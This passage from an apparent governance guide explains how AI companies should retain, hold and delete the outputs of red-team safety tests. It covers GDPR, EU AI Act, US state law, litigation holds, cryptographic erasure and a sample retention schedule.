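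Both sides also need to agree on a publication date. Under its policies, Anthropic asks outsiders who report flaws in its systems to coordinate the timing with the company, but sets a deadline when it reports flaws in other people's software. A default deadline in both cases would be fairer, with extensions for flaws that require retraining a model, since a developer can't always do that in 30 days.

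## How long to keep artifacts and how to delete them

A tester who waits six months for a developer to fix a flaw has to keep the evidence until then. After that, most copies of the harmful output are a liability, and European data protection law may require a company to delete them. Other laws require companies to keep records of their tests for up to ten years. These duties only partly conflict, because the record-keeping laws mostly concern what a test found, while data protection law concerns the people who appear in the material.

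### Whose personal data a test contains

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person. It applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer services to people there. The UK has kept most of the same rules. The American company in the running example would probably have to follow them when handling prompts taken from European users' conversations and information about testers at a European office.

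Some of the 900 abusive texts may name real people, and a false statement about a real person is still personal data. Article 9 bars a company from processing data that reveals someone's race, politics, religion, health or sex life, among other things, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this rule also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly, such as a spouse's name from which a reader could infer a person's sexual orientation.

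Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where the law authorises it. If a model invents a fraud conviction for a real banker, the company may have no right to keep the output with the banker's name. Testers can avoid much of this problem by writing prompts about invented people, although a model may still name real people.

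Testers sometimes reuse users' conversations as prompts. Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash didn't expect a red teamer to turn the question into an attack. The company has to check that the new use is compatible with the reason it collected the conversation, and it should change the identifying details in any case.

The testers' own data is easy to overlook. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a red teamer's prompts and a second reader's corrections of a reviewer's labels are probably personal data too. Records from a wellbeing programme are health data under Article 9. The clinic should hold them under its own professional rules, and nobody should copy them into the test archive, even to explain a gap in the labelling.

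### What the GDPR requires

The main rules are in Article 5 of the GDPR. Under purpose limitation, a company collects data for a stated purpose and doesn't use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose needs, and storage limitation requires the company to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The article doesn't set a retention period, so the company has to choose one and be able to defend it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

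Under Article 17, people can demand that a company erase their data, for instance when it no longer needs them. The company normally has one month to respond. A script can search 20,000 outputs for a name in seconds, but it will miss misspellings and people who are described but not named. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if EU or national law requires it to keep them. An American court order doesn't count as such a requirement, though the exception for legal claims may cover it.

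The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom. Article 5 lets a company reuse personal data for research and store it for longer, and Article 17 lets the company refuse an erasure request that would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In return, Article 89 requires the company to adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and to use anonymous data wherever that would serve the purpose.

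If a woman named in one of the 900 threats asks for erasure, the company has to replace her name with a placeholder, because doing so won't seriously impair the study. The exemption also doesn't lift the ban in Article 9, so the company needs a further exception, such as a national law on research.

It's also unclear whether a routine test before a release counts as research. Privately funded work can qualify, but European regulators expect the project to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field. A study with a written protocol and a plan to publish has a stronger case than a release check that nobody outside the company will see. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly allows commercial research to count. The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, but companies shouldn't rely on it unless it becomes law.

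### What the company has to keep

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that already had a model on the market by then has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance.

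Article 53 gives no retention period. However, Article 54 requires a non-EU provider, such as an American company, to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market (Measure 10.1). The minimum for records of serious incidents is five years.

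Scores and settings satisfy most of this duty, because a description with results doesn't have to contain every output. But the code also calls for signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. These evaluations include those on weapons and cyberattacks, where raw outputs are most dangerous to keep. If a company draws the samples from all its attempts, most will be refusals. If one contains a working method, the company should ask the AI Office to accept a description instead or view the answer on site.

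US state laws require less. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model, and the largest must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law imposes no general duty to keep test outputs.

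New York nearly required more than California does. Its RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, required developers to keep enough detail on specific tests and results for a third party to repeat them, according to the National Law Review. The legislature then replaced that text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, has the same five-year rule for blacked-out passages as California. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

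The change makes it easier for a developer to delete dangerous outputs, but it removes the duty that would have helped outsiders most. A developer could have met the original requirement by keeping the prompts, settings and scores but not the outputs.

### How a lawsuit suspends deletion

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if its own policy says to delete it. If the company fails to take reasonable steps to do so and the evidence cannot be recovered, a court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side's case under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up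 to 20 years in prison.

The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copying their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced them. OpenAI's policy was to erase a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to order OpenAI to preserve every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

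On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. A user who deleted a chat on 1 May could have expected it to be gone by the end of the month, but OpenAI had to keep it with no end date.

The duty to save new logs lasted four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, probably because privacy laws are stricter there. It also had to keep saving new logs from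 accounts linked to websites that the newspapers identified.

Preserving the logs also made them available to the other side. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. In March 2026 she added 88 million older logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

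In July 2026 the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the order. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, so losing the logs could hurt OpenAI more than producing them would have. They had also asked for certain internal evaluations that OpenAI made after the lawsuits began. The court refused but left them free to ask again, so a company can't assume that its test results will stay out of a lawsuit.

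A company should build its store so that a legal hold can apply to individual artifacts. Suppose someone named in one of the 900 abusive texts sues. If the software can only switch off deletion for the whole store, the company will have to keep all 20,000 outputs, including the weapon instructions, because of a dispute over one text. Giving each artifact a reference number lets the lawyer hold the relevant ones while the rest are deleted on schedule. The hold should change only the deletion date, and the same few people should have access to the files.

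### The periods companies publish

AI companies publish retention periods for users' conversations. In 2025, Anthropic kept flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from the systems that flag them for up to seven. OpenAI normally kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Google kept the equivalent Gemini logs for 55 days, and consumer chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years. Companies revise these policies often, so the current periods may differ.

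These periods don't cover the output of the companies' own safety tests, and the companies mostly don't disclose how long they keep it. Anthropic must have kept at least some transcripts for about seven months, since it overlooked the January incident until August 2026. Publishing a retention period for test data would help an attacker very little, and it would let outsiders see whether a company destroys evidence before anyone can ask for it.

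Anthropic keeps the scores for flagged chats longer than the text of the chats. This is a good model for test data, because the scores are less harmful than the text and can be kept longer.

### What deletion does to a disk

Ordinary deletion usually removes only the entry that records where a file is on the disk. The file's contents stay there until something overwrites them, and free software can often recover them.

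The current US guidance on erasing data from storage media is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the second revision of Special Publication 800-88, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in September 2025. It leaves most technical details to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883. The July 2025 public draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three levels of erasure.

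| Level | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites every location that a user can reach | Simple recovery tools |
| Purge | Special commands, strong magnets or destruction of the encryption key make the data unrecoverable; the disk may still be usable | The best laboratories |
| Destroy | Someone melts, burns or otherwise destroys the disk | The best laboratories |

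Overwriting works less well on modern drives than on old ones, because a flash drive spreads data across spare cells that the user can't reach. In one example from the draft, a drive stores data across 1,024 gigabytes but the user can access only 900, so overwriting could miss up to 124. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, because it adds very little protection. Shredding has also become less reliable, because each fragment now holds more data.

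A company that rents cloud storage can't physically destroy the disk, and it usually doesn't know which disk holds its files. The draft says that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method there. The company encrypts each file before storing it and later destroys the key, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves only scrambled data. It has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup. The method also fails if someone stored the file unencrypted before turning on encryption. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, lists separate guidance for cloud and virtual storage as still in development.

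The number of keys determines how precisely a company can delete. With one key for the whole store, it can't erase a single answer without losing everything. With a separate key for each of the four handling classes each month, it needs 48 keys a year and can let a month's material expire together. To meet individual erasure requests, it needs a key for each artifact, and software can easily manage the keys for 20,000 files.

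Cryptographic erasure works only as long as nobody can break the encryption. The encrypted data may remain on somebody else's disk for years, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a reason for caution. This risk hardly matters when the data is an insult, but for the two sealed answers the company should use disks it owns, destroy the keys and then destroy the disks.

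### Backups, vendors and models

If the company makes nightly backups and keeps each for 90 days, a file it deletes today will survive in the backups for about three months. To meet a 12-month retention limit, the company must therefore delete the main copy after nine months, unless destroying the file's encryption key also makes the backups unreadable. Restoring an old backup can bring deleted files back, so the company should keep a list of their reference numbers and delete those files again after every restoration.

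When a vendor handles personal data on the company's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends. The company should ask for written confirmation that covers the vendor's own backups and subcontractors. Article 19 also requires the company to tell everyone who received the data about any erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so the company needs a record of who received what.

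An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Software uses embeddings to find or group similar texts. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered the exact wording of 92% of short texts, about 25 words long, from their embeddings, even though the numbers look meaningless to a person. An embedding of a dangerous answer should therefore have the same access rules and deletion date as the answer.

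Deleting data from classifiers and fine-tuned models is harder, because nobody can find one training example among a model's weights and remove it. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely someone is to extract the data, from the model itself or through ordinary questions. A classifier that returns only a score reveals much less than a model that writes text. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 after the photo app Everalbum trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent.

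Retraining without the deleted material is the surest remedy, but it can be expensive. A company can reduce the cost by splitting the training data into ten parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. It then needs to retrain only one of the ten models to remove an example, though the combined model may be less accurate. Simpler precautions are to remove names before training and to keep a list of which artifacts went into which model.

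### Checking and recording a deletion

Software may show a file as deleted when it has removed only the pointer to it. To check, the company can plant a few harmless files with unique strings in the store at the start of a test and let them expire with the rest. It can then search the main store, the backups and the chat tools for those strings. It can also pick 300 deleted files at random and try to open them by reference number. If none opens, the 95% upper bound on the share of deleted files still there is about 1%, but only for the places it searched.

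Cryptographic erasure destroys the keys and leaves the encrypted data in place, so it needs a different check. The evidence is a record showing that the files were encrypted from the start and that every copy of the key is gone. Someone other than the administrator who destroyed the keys should review that record.

The deletion record should list the reference numbers, the handling class, the date, the method, the places covered, any copies still waiting to expire, and the people who carried out and checked the deletion. It shouldn't include a plain hash of a short text or describe the content in enough detail to recreate it.

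### A retention schedule for the invented evaluation

The schedule below assumes that the test ends on 1 February 2027 and that the company sells a general-purpose model in the EU and counts as a provider under US reporting law. The periods run from the end of the test and also apply to backups, except where noted in the table.

| Material | Raw output | Redacted text | Score or written record | Who can extend |
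|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 abusive texts | 12 months (judgement) | Random 100, for three years (judgement) | Ten years after the model goes on the EU market (law) | Safety lead and privacy officer |
| 19,000 unflagged outputs | 12 months (judgement) | Random 300, for three years (judgement) | As above (law) | Safety lead and privacy officer |
| 68 technical answers in the ordinary and limited classes | 12 months (judgement) | None | As above (law) | Safety lead and privacy officer |
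| 10 answers for named readers | Until engineers confirm the repair, at most six months (judgement) | None | As above (law) | Head of security, for three months at a time |
| 2 sealed answers | As the government agency directs (law if they contain nuclear secrets, otherwise judgement) | None | Reference number and date, ten years (judgement) | The agency |
| 18 other sexual images | 30 days after labelling (judgement) | None | Ten years after the model goes on the EU market (law) | Company lawyer |
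| 2 images of an apparent child | One year from the report (law) | None | Account of what happened, without the images or prompts, ten years (judgement) | Company lawyer, only where the law allows |
| Names of testers and reviewers | 12 months, then codes only (judgement) | None | None | Privacy officer |

The ten-year entries are legal requirements only for results that the company must include in the model's technical documentation. Keeping the score of every attempt is a cautious way to support those results. The company keeps any samples in a report to the AI Office for the code's period instead. Attack prompts have the same handling class as the answers they produce. The company can keep the prompts it reuses for as long as it offers the model, if someone confirms each year that they are still useful. However, it deletes the prompts that produced the two images when it deletes the images.

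Keeping most raw output for twelve months is a compromise. That is longer than the seven months that Anthropic's overlooked incident went unnoticed, and it gives the company time to correct a faulty grader. A company that tests agents might reasonably choose two years, because agent transcripts can hide a break-in. The ten most useful technical answers are deleted sooner because a leak would do more harm, and because the company could probably regenerate similar answers from the saved model and prompts if an auditor needed them.

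After a year, the company would hold about 400 redacted texts from the original 20,000 outputs, plus the sealed answers and anything under a legal hold. An auditor could still use the 100 abusive texts to estimate the grader's precision to within about seven percentage points.

Each extension needs a written reason and a new deletion date. If nobody requests an extension, the software deletes the material. The test lead can't approve an extension alone, because researchers tend to think old data might be useful someday. Deleting material early should need the same approval.
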